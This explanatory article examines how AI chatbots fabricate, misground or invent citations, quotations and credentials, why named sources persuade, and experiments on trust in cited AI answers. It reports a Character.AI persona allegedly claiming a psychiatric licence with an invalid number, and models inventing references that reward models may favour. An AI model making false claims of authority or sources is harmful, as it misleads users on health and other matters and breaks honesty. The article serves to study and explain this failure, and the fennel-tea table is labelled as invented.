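# Borrowed Authority and Invented Sources in AI Answers

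## What is a borrowed or invented attribution?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers often attribute claims to a source, such as a study, a professor, a court case or a public health agency. A reader who would dismiss a bare claim may accept it when it begins with "a 2019 trial found", even without seeing the trial. Borrowed authority is the credibility a claim gains from a named source, expert or institution rather than from evidence the reader has seen.

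People often borrow authority, mostly with good reason, since nobody can rerun every medical trial. This works as long as the source exists and contains what the writer reports. Language models break both conditions often enough that a research field has formed around the problem, though its terms are not yet settled. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on models that link their text to evidence. Of these, 75% referred to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with some using more than one term. Roughly, a citation points to a particular work, a quotation reproduces the source's words, and attribution covers both, along with looser appeals that identify no particular work.

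### One claim, six attributions

The health claim in this example, that two cups of fennel tea a day halve the number of migraine attacks, is made up, and so are the names in the table. Suppose that Marsh, Dahl and Amsel are real researchers and that Marsh's trial did find this effect.

| Form | What the chatbot writes | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound citation | "Fennel tea halves migraine attacks (Marsh, 2019)." | Marsh ran the trial and reported this result. |
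| Fabricated citation | "Fennel tea halves migraine attacks (Ellery and Voss, 2021)." | No such article exists. |
| Misgrounded citation | "Fennel tea halves migraine attacks (Dahl, 2016)." | Dahl's article exists, but Dahl tested the tea on stomach cramps. |
| Invented quotation | "As the neurologist Dr. Amsel puts it, 'Fennel tea halves attacks.'" | Amsel never said or wrote this. |
| Vague attribution | "Studies show that fennel tea halves migraine attacks." | The chatbot names no study. |
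| Claimed licence | "As a licensed neurologist, I can tell you that fennel tea halves attacks." | No medical board has licensed the chatbot. |

The claim is the same in every row, but the rows differ in what a reader would find by checking and how much work that takes.

When the citation is sound, a reader who opens Marsh's article will find the result there. The reader still can't be sure whether the tea works, because a trial can be small, badly run or wrong by chance.

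A fabricated citation seldom looks wrong, because each part is plausible even though the combination matches no publication. Searching for its title in a library index usually exposes it. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the typical faults: a respectable journal paired with a title it never published, real surnames from the field combined into a team that never wrote together, a title very close to that of a real paper, or a correctly formatted identifier that leads nowhere.

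A careful reader who clicks a reference's link also has to compare the title, authors and year with the page that opens. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and in some of them the link opened a different paper from the one described. A reviewer who sees a real paper load may check no further. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts 4 such cases among the 100, compared with 66 citations that were entirely invented.

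Searching an index won't expose a misgrounded citation, because the cited source, like Dahl's article, exists. The reader has to read the source, and sometimes needs training to see the mismatch. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI legal research tools, counts an answer as misgrounded if it misinterprets its source or cites an inapplicable one, such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction. A layperson could read that case, find the rule the chatbot stated, and not realize that the case doesn't apply. Human scholars also misground citations. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) reviews earlier research, which estimated that 10% to 20% of citations are inconsistent with the cited paper's results.

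An invented quotation is even harder to check if the chatbot doesn't say where Amsel wrote or said it. A failed search then proves little, since Amsel might have said the words in an unrecorded lecture, and asking Amsel may be the only conclusive check. If the chatbot does name a text, the reader can search it for the words. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) places a false quotation attributed to a real paper, with flawless bibliographic details, at the highest of its three levels of severity.

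The phrase "studies show" gives the reader nothing to look up. The reader can ask the chatbot which studies it means, but it may reply with a fabricated citation or with a real paper that it found afterwards to fit the sentence. A safer check is to ignore the attribution and search for evidence on the claim.

The claimed licence differs from the other forms because the chatbot presents itself as the authority. Pennsylvania sued over one such claim in May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to chatbot characters. He chose a character named "Emilie", described as a doctor of psychiatry, and wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment.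 It said it had attended medical school at Imperial College London and was registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too and supplied a number, PS306189, which the state says is not valid. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

A reader can check the licence number with the licensing board. These are the state's allegations, and the company disputes their significance. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that a company spokesperson called the characters fictional and pointed to "prominent disclaimers in every chat". The firm doubts that this defence will hold against such specific claims. A licence number encourages readers to trust a particular piece of advice, even when a disclaimer warns them about the whole conversation.

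### True, supported, used

Whether a cited sentence is true, whether its source supports it, and whether the model used that source are three separate questions. Opening the source shows whether it supports the sentence, but the source may be mistaken, or the model may have produced the sentence without using it. For example, "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true whatever anyone cites for it. An encyclopedia article supports the sentence if it states the same fact, and a model has used the article if the article's text contributed to the answer.

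Each property can hold without the others. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that learned the answer "Berlin" in training and cites a document about the city's nightlife because it contains that word. The claim is true, but the document doesn't support it, and the model didn't use the document to produce it.

A cited source can support a claim that is false and that the model produced without using the source. For example, a model might repeat from its training the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, then attach a magazine article that repeats the same myth.

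When a model misreads a source, it has used the source, but the source does not support what the model writes. For example, a model might read a trial report in which a drug cut headaches by 5% and write that the drug cut them by 50%.

An AI answer can accurately report what its source says and still be false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the AI summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The article did make that claim, and the system apparently drew on it.

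The gap between support and use is the least familiar of these. A citation is *unfaithful* when the source may support the claim but played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the model used the source and the source supports the statement, so the citation of the misread headache trial isn't faithful by their definition either.

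Nobody can spot an unfaithful citation just by reading the answer, because the text would be the same either way. Researchers have to change the model's input and see what changes in the output. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and a question, and had it end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

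Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found 57% in a similar test on a much larger model. The results are hard to compare because the earlier test planted different text and counted only the reruns in which the model repeated its old statement. A citation that moves with four pasted words is clearly not tracking where the answer came from. But neither test rules out that the model used the right source, here the Ledger article, to write the answer and only chose the wrong citation number.

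### How a model writes a reference

Training starts with an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

A language model writes a reference the same way it writes everything else. Suppose an answer about headaches has reached the words "a 2019 trial by". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and surnames score high, especially those common in headache research. The program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for what follows: a second author, a title with "randomized" in it, a journal, a page range. This procedure doesn't include looking the paper up in a catalogue.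 If the paper is famous, its details appeared so often in the training text that the most likely tokens spell out the real reference. The model still produces text in the form of a reference when the paper is obscure or doesn't exist.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placed at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. The real dissertation dates from 2001, and no chatbot got its title or year right, though all three titles would have suited a computer scientist in his field.

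In retrieval, the system fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the model's input, so the model can copy the title of a real article. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, most systems that use outside documents fetch them before the model writes. A smaller group looks for support after the model writes, which makes the citation unfaithful by design, even if the source supports the text.

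Fetching documents makes a model less likely to invent attributions, but it can still do so because it generates the whole answer token by token, including web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models with real search results fabricated 3–13% of the addresses they cited. Retrieval can also bring errors from the fetched page into the answer, as in the bee example.

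### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which typically begins by training the model to imitate example answers. If those examples cite sources, the model learns the form of a citation. Whether it also learns to cite only sources that exist depends on what information it can draw on.

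Next, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Because human judgments are slow and costly, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would choose. They then have the assistant write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare answers, can replace the raters, and developers also use such judges to test finished models. When a question has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, a simple program can assign the reward.

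A reward model's score predicts which answers raters will prefer. If the raters opened the sources before choosing, the score should tend to favour real ones. If they judged by appearance, a well-formed invented reference can score as high as a genuine one, and an AI judge that does not look up sources can make the same mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also claims that raters' preference for confident answers leads models to fabricate. That claim needs separate evidence, because showing what raters prefer does not show how training on their preferences affects a model. Some evidence points the other way, as Kalai and colleagues note that this kind of post-training has reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

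### Invention without intent

A model can fabricate a citation without trying to deceive anyone. To deceive is to try to make someone believe what you think is false, and next-token prediction can produce a reference to a nonexistent article without any such aim. A fabricated citation in a student's essay looks like a lie because a person who makes up a reference nearly always knows it. Shao bases an account of AI errors on this difference, and argues that tools designed against human misinformation fit these errors badly because they assume a communicator with motives.

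Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* agrees that the model is guessing but credits it with more awareness. The essay compares it to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin and cites "historian John Smith" in case that happens to be right. In training, a lucky guess is rewarded and a wrong one is penalized no more than a blank, so the model always guesses. The author first meant to call such guesses lies, because features linked to deception become active inside models as they make things up. He dropped the word because the model isn't withholding a better answer.

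The two accounts differ over whether a model can detect that its answer may be wrong. There is some evidence that it can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models judged fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were to be right. Such a signal of doubt is far from an aim to mislead, but it matters in practice because a model that has one could learn to abstain.

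A model might sometimes deceive, but a false attribution alone is weak evidence of deception. For example, the "Emilie" character was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient". In a scene set up that way, the likely next words after a question about a licence are a yes and a plausible number.

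## Why does a named expert or institution make a claim more believable?

Psychologists studied borrowed authority for decades before chatbots existed. They call it source credibility, meaning how expert and how honest an audience believes a source to be. In the basic experiment, researchers give different people the same message, attributed to different sources, and then compare their opinions. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of this work and found that highly credible sources are generally more persuasive than less credible ones, although under some conditions high credibility makes a message less persuasive.

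### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on questions then in dispute, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication. Some booklets named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the source of the submarine article, while others named *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, as the source of the same text. Five days before receiving the booklets, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

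The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions, who produced 244 readings of an article. Right after reading, a net 23.0% of opinions had moved towards the article when it carried a trusted name, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well either way, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct.

Hovland and Weiss write that some of these sources were "fictitious (but plausible)" but don't identify them. One was probably the *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine*, whose name is very close to that of the real *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the students who rated the *Biology and Medicine* journal, 94.7% found it trustworthy.

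Every version of the experiment named a source, so it can't show whether the trusted names helped or the distrusted ones hurt. Hovland and Weiss attribute the difference mainly to students rejecting distrusted sources. Borrowed authority usually involves adding a respectable source to a claim that had none, and the experiment didn't test the effect of doing that.

*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, a 1998 meta-analysis, pooled experiments that tested a message with and without the sources of its information. Across 23 comparisons with 5,358 people, citing sources made messages more persuasive, but the correlation was only 0.064. It was 0.073 in the 13 comparisons where the messages differed only in whether they cited sources. If half the audience is persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.073 means that about 54% are persuaded with sources and 46% without.

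Citing sources also made the communicator seem more credible, with a correlation of 0.169, though this estimate comes from four comparisons involving 553 people. Nearly all the cited sources were reputable. The few experiments with poor sources had conflicting results. Citing them was less persuasive than citing nothing in one experiment and more persuasive in another.

### How the effect fades

Four weeks after the reading, Hovland and Weiss gave the students the same questionnaire again without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The net change since before the reading was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage.

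Hovland and Weiss concluded that students no longer thought of the source along with the claim, so their distrust of the source no longer led them to reject the claim. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the result well, because most students could still name the source when asked. Even among those who had disagreed with a distrusted source from the start, 55.3% could.

Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a discredited message the sleeper effect, and for a long time they disagreed about whether it was real. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, recount that a 1973 review found it so unreliable that it advised researchers to assume there was no effect. Psychologists disagreed partly because the effect had two definitions. In the weak form, agreement with a discredited message only has to fall less than agreement with a credible one. The strong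 form requires agreement to rise by more than it does among people who never saw the message, and Hovland and Weiss had no such comparison group.

The meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín did find an increase over time, but only when the arguments and the discrediting information both made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the source's faults after reading it. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues had seen the same effect of order in a series of 17 experiments. They suggested that the message and the warning both lose influence over time, but that a warning that comes last loses it faster.

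Corrections may therefore not last, because belief in a claim is most likely to rebound when someone reads a good argument for it and only then learns that its source is worthless. However, none of these experiments exposed a source as invented, and readers may remember that a source was fabricated for longer than they remember that it merely lacked credibility.

### When people weigh the source

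Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, asked when people rely on the source and when on the argument. They had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a recording which proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

- **Stakes.** Half the students read that the change might come the next year, when it would affect them. The others read that it would come in ten years.
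- **Source.** The recording was based on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments.** The strong version offered data, for example that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken an exam like this and now held a prestigious academic post.

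The same man read every version aloud. The table shows students' average attitude to the exam on a standardized scale, where higher means more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
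| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, the students relied on the arguments. Better arguments raised the average by more than a point, while a better source raised it by 0.2 at most. When the exam was ten years off, the source mattered more. The Commission's name raised the average by 0.52 with strong arguments and by 0.89 with weak ones. Petty and colleagues argue that because judging an argument takes effort, people save that effort for questions that affect them and otherwise rely on the source's name.

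The evidence for the shift towards the source is limited because the result only just reached statistical significance. Students also saw less difference between the two sources than one might expect. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 when the report came from the Commission and 5.7 when it came from the high-school class. The quality of the arguments affected this rating more, with 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. So people also judge a source's expertise by what it says, and a good argument can make an obscure source look qualified.

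Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern. Uninvolved students relied on how likable the speaker was, while involved students relied on how many arguments the message contained. Petty and colleagues objected that anyone can notice that a message has many arguments without judging any of them, so they varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number fixed. A reader can likewise be impressed by a long list of references without opening any of them.

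Later work narrowed the finding. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) pooled 54 data sets with attitudes measured at least twice after the message. People's ability and motivation to think changed the source's influence only if they had no prior attitude on the topic and couldn't form one from the message. In that situation the source's effect was also short-lived. A person looking up an unfamiliar drug is often in this position, and caring about the answer doesn't help much if they can't follow the pharmacology.

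These results help explain why reviewers of the field say the effect of source credibility depends on conditions. Pornpitakpan sorts these conditions into five groups: source, message, channel, receiver and destination (the kind of response the message aims at). Researchers have studied message and receiver conditions the most.

### Nonsense from a physicist

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested source credibility using statements that contained no argument. The statements came from the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings buzzwords into grammatical but meaningless sentences. Each of 10,195 people in 24 countries rated two statements, one attributed to "a spiritual authority in world religions" and one to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics". The authorities'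 names, Saul J. Adrian and Edward K. Leal, were made up. The researchers swapped the names and statements between the two roles so that neither could account for the result.

On average, participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale. The scientist scored higher in every country, although the researchers had predicted no overall difference. The gap was smaller among more religious people, but it did not reverse. 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's.

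The 76% may overstate how gullible participants were, because the typical answer was the midpoint, which may just mean "I can't tell", and they had nothing to gain from being right. They may also have been responding to more than the job title, since the scientist appeared in an old-fashioned suit in front of a chalkboard of equations, and the guru in robes against a purple galaxy. And because every statement had an author, the gap could come from trust in scientists, distrust of gurus or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which pseudo-profound nonsense seemed deeper with a famous name such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama attached than with no author.

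Favoring the scientist can be reasonable even here. As Hoogeveen and colleagues point out, many true scientific claims sound implausible to a layperson, such as the claim that injecting a virus can prevent a disease. When people can't judge a claim by its content, what they know about the source may be the best evidence they have.

### Why deferring usually works

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, give a broader defence of this kind of trust. Other people are mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so it is useful to listen to them. The main danger is that they sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move among strangers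 without fear but casually monitor everyone's path, and watch more closely when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

Vigilance towards a source means asking whether it is competent and benevolent, that is, whether it knows the truth and intends to share it. Vigilance towards content means checking a claim against what one already believes. If a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to lower their confidence in the source or the belief.

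Some psychologists hold instead that people believe whatever they hear and examine it only afterwards, if at all. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite later experiments in which the automatic belief disappeared for statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". That fits the exam study, in which students examined the arguments when the outcome affected them.

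Few people can test a physicist's competence themselves. Institutions do it for them through exams, licences and peer review, and show the result by granting a title or publishing a paper in a journal. They also punish people who claim qualifications they don't have. Deferring to experts is usually sensible, mainly because a reader who trusts a named professor is relying on these checks without having to repeat them. Readers give an invented professor the same trust, although nobody has carried out the checks.

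Sperber and colleagues admit that the system has weak points. They think people are vigilant mostly in face-to-face conversation, and they call vigilance towards ideas that spread through a whole population "short-sighted". A reputation can grow simply because people repeat it, though few of them have any independent reason to believe it.

Listeners' vigilance may also keep speakers honest. Sperber (2013) defends this view against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*. If Sperber is right, named sources have been reliable partly because writers expected some readers to check them.

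### What a named source is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a named source should count. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a reader has no idea whether a claim is true and gives it a probability of 0.5. The reader knows from experience that writers name a source for 60% of their true claims and 15% of their false ones.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true, and 300 of those come with a source. The other 500 are false, and 75 of those come with a source. So 300 of the 375 sourced claims are true, and the reader should believe a sourced claim with a probability of 0.8:

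0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.8

A named source raises the reader's probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8, even if the reader never opens the source. A missing source lowers it from 0.5 to 0.32, because only 200 of the 625 unsourced claims are true.

The result depends on the ratio of 60 to 15, and readers can disagree about that ratio. Someone who thinks a certain kind of expert is more likely to endorse a false claim than a true one should believe a claim less after that expert endorses it. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention Bayesian accounts that use this reasoning to explain why strong conservatives who distrust science can become less convinced of human-caused warming when they hear that scientists agree on it.

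Now suppose that writers can invent sources freely and name one for 90% of their claims, whether true or false. Of the 1,000 claims, 450 true ones and 450 false ones now have a source, so a reader's belief in a sourced claim should stay at 0.5. A reader who still gives a sourced claim a 0.8 probability of being true will expect 720 of the 900 sourced claims to be true, when only 450 are.

A named source was evidence for a claim because sources were harder to find for false claims than for true ones. A writer could often find a study that reported a true claim, but supporting a false one meant finding a study that was wrong, misreporting one that was right, or inventing one and risking disgrace when somebody looked it up. If naming a source had taken a day's work for every claim, true or false, fewer claims would have had sources, but those that did would have been no more likely to be true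 than the rest.

A language model can write a reference for a false claim as easily as for a true one, unless something ties its references to real documents. Experiments with AI answers could test whether readers have adjusted to this.

When some writers freely invent sources, careful writers' sources also become less convincing. Suppose half of the claims come from careful writers and half from writers who freely invent sources, and the reader can't tell them apart. Sources then accompany 75% of true claims and 52.5% of false ones, so a named source should raise the reader's belief in a claim only to about 0.59, even if the writer researched it thoroughly.

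Readers can recover the lost information by checking sources. Suppose a reader of the free inventors opens every source and discards those that don't exist or don't support the claim, and that 60% of all true claims and 15% of all false ones still have a source afterward. The reader can then return to a belief of 0.8 in each of those claims, but must check 900 sources to find the 375 that exist and support their claims.

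## Do citations raise trust in AI answers even when they are wrong?

In two experiments from the spring of 2024, adding links to an AI answer made people trust it slightly more. This suggests that readers had not fully adjusted to how easily language models invent references, since readers who had would give a link little weight before opening it. Both papers also report that wrong links raise trust, but the evidence for that is weaker than their abstracts imply.

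### Links to unrelated pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. A website sent each question to GPT-4, cut the answer to at most three sentences, and showed it with zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

After GPT-4 had answered, the website searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the top results, so GPT-4 had not used those pages to write the text. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the website instead attached links it had found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could come with a link to a page about tax returns.

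| Citations shown | Average trust (1–10) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One link raised the average trust rating by 0.37 points and five links raised it by 0.44. That difference is small enough to be chance, so one link did about as much as five. Both effects are modest, at less than a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread, which was about 2.4 points. Trust also had little room to rise, since people rated answers without any source nearly 8 out of 10.

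These averages mix relevant and random links. To separate them, Ding and colleagues fitted an equation that also allowed for age, education, politics and other traits. Without those traits, it reads:

trust = baseline + 0.394 (if the answer has a citation) − 0.268 (if the citation is random)

A relevant link therefore adds 0.394 points, and a random link adds 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126. This second increase is the main basis for the abstract's statement that the increase "held true even when the citations were random". Ding and colleagues did not test whether it differs from zero. The spread of the ratings and the size of the groups imply a standard error of about 0.11, so an increase of this size could easily arise by chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

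They did directly compare answers with random links to answers without links, but only for random links that participants had looked at, which were far less common than the ones nobody looked at. The answers with random links averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance.

The finding that people trusted random links less than relevant ones is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a small numeral, and participants had to hold the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for only about 10% of cited answers. In the other 90%, a random link looked the same as a relevant one. For the checked answers to account for the whole gap of 0.268, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. Yet the checked answers with random links averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers in general. The gap seems more likely to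 come from a chance difference between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got relevant ones than from a reaction to the links.

### The same text with and without links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the population. Everyone read the same answers from Google's AI search to the same nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Only the presentation differed. One group of 814 people saw the plain AI answer, and another of 785 saw it with clickable reference links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the average of the five ratings was the measure of trust.

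Links raised trust by 0.091 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. The increase in trust is about 0.08 of a standard deviation, roughly half of what Ding and colleagues found. It is probably real, but less certain than the standard analysis suggests. In that analysis, the odds of such a result arising by chance were below 1 in 1,000, but when Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, about 3% of the shuffles gave an effect at least as large.

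The links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. Trust rose significantly for only three of the nine questions: whether AI will replace jobs, whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime, and how governments fight inflation. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, while people largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. Li and Aral's results don't fit that pattern neatly, because links had no detectable effect on trust in the vaccine answer, which was among the most factual.

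Li and Aral tested the effect of wrong links by altering some of the answers shown to the links group. Trust in the altered answers was 0.021 points lower, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that references induce trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken".

They altered only one link per answer, though. In five of the seven answers used for this test, they replaced a link with a dead one, and in the other two they replaced it with a working link to an irrelevant page. They left any other links as Google had supplied them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one link is bad, not when all of an answer's sources are invented.

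The effect of one bad link plausibly ranges from a loss of about 0.05 points to a gain of about 0.01, so an answer with one bad link probably kept at least part of the 0.091 points that links had added. For irrelevant pages alone, the range is wider, from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of links without this test detecting it.

The most telling error came from Google, not the researchers. Google's answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes and increasing government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Because no valid version of the answer existed, Li and Aral left it out of their comparison of good and bad links, but they kept it in the comparison between links and no links. Inflation was one of the three questions on which links significantly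 raised trust, so people trusted a partly backwards answer more when it came with references, even though the title of one reference showed the mistake.

### Where the two experiments differ

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when the links were random, but Li and Aral found no such drop. Ding's website replaced every link with a random one, while Li and Aral replaced only one. Li and Aral also compared each person's ratings of altered answers with the same person's ratings of intact ones, so their result doesn't depend on some people being more trusting than others. Such differences between people may well explain Ding's result.

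If so, the two studies barely conflict. In both, a wrong link could affect only people who looked at it, and most probably did not. Li and Aral looked for signs that participants had noticed a bad link and found none. Even participants who were given one in the first answer, where those with links spent the most time, trusted that answer and later ones about as much as everyone else did.

Neither experiment tested a fabricated citation with plausible authors, title and journal. Ding's random links led to real pages, and Li and Aral's links were dead. An invented reference might raise trust more than either, because its title can match the claim perfectly. Both experiments took place in March and early April 2024, and readers have since had more than two years to become warier of AI citations, or more used to them.

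### How often people check

Participants in Ding's experiment looked at the address of a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 looked at least once. When an answer had five links, 58% of people looked, compared with 25% when it had one. Some of these looks may have been accidental, since the website counted any movement of the mouse over a numeral, which is more likely to happen by chance with five numerals than with one.

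Outside experiments, people seem to check sources even less. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked a source inside the AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages with a summary. The Decoder's headline gives this as 1% of users, but the share of users who ever click may be higher, since someone who rarely clicks may still do so occasionally.

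Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. This doesn't prove that the summary caused the difference, because Google shows summaries far more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real queries through Google in late 2024. AI answers appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions, but for only 4% of queries aimed at finding a particular website, where people search in order to click through to it.

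Paid participants with a difficult task check sources more often. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 404 people, most of whom also received answers from a supposed AI search engine. Those who received AI answers clicked a link for roughly a third of them, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources about twice as often as that. One participant considered it enough for a link's title to give the same answer as the AI, a test that a fabricated reference with a fitting title would also pass.

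The AI answers also replaced other kinds of checking. Participants who had them searched the internet for an estimated 19% of the questions, compared with 93% for participants who didn't.

Readers who skip an answer's sources can't judge them by how well the answer is written. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an evaluation of a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Expert reviewers objected to a cited source in more than a third of the answers based on web search, almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant, even though the answers were fluent and on topic.

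### Does checking lower trust?

In Ding's experiment, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The abstract calls this a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which makes it sound as if checking did the damage. But participants decided for themselves when to check, and at least three explanations fit the result:

- A participant already doubted the answer and checked it for that reason.
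- The answer was strange or the question hard, which both lowered trust and prompted a look at the source.
- The participant looked at the source, saw that it was irrelevant, and lost trust.

Only the last of these explanations implies that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to come before checking. They started from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic and doesn't stay to watch. Their equation also uses trust to predict checking. After participants checked a random link, their trust in the next few answers did not fall. This is weak evidence against the last explanation, because a bad link might make people doubt one answer but not the chatbot.

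Li and Aral found that people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more on its page, about one extra click per ten answers for each additional point of trust. But they counted every click on the page, including those on the rating buttons, so their count is a poor measure of how much people checked the answers.

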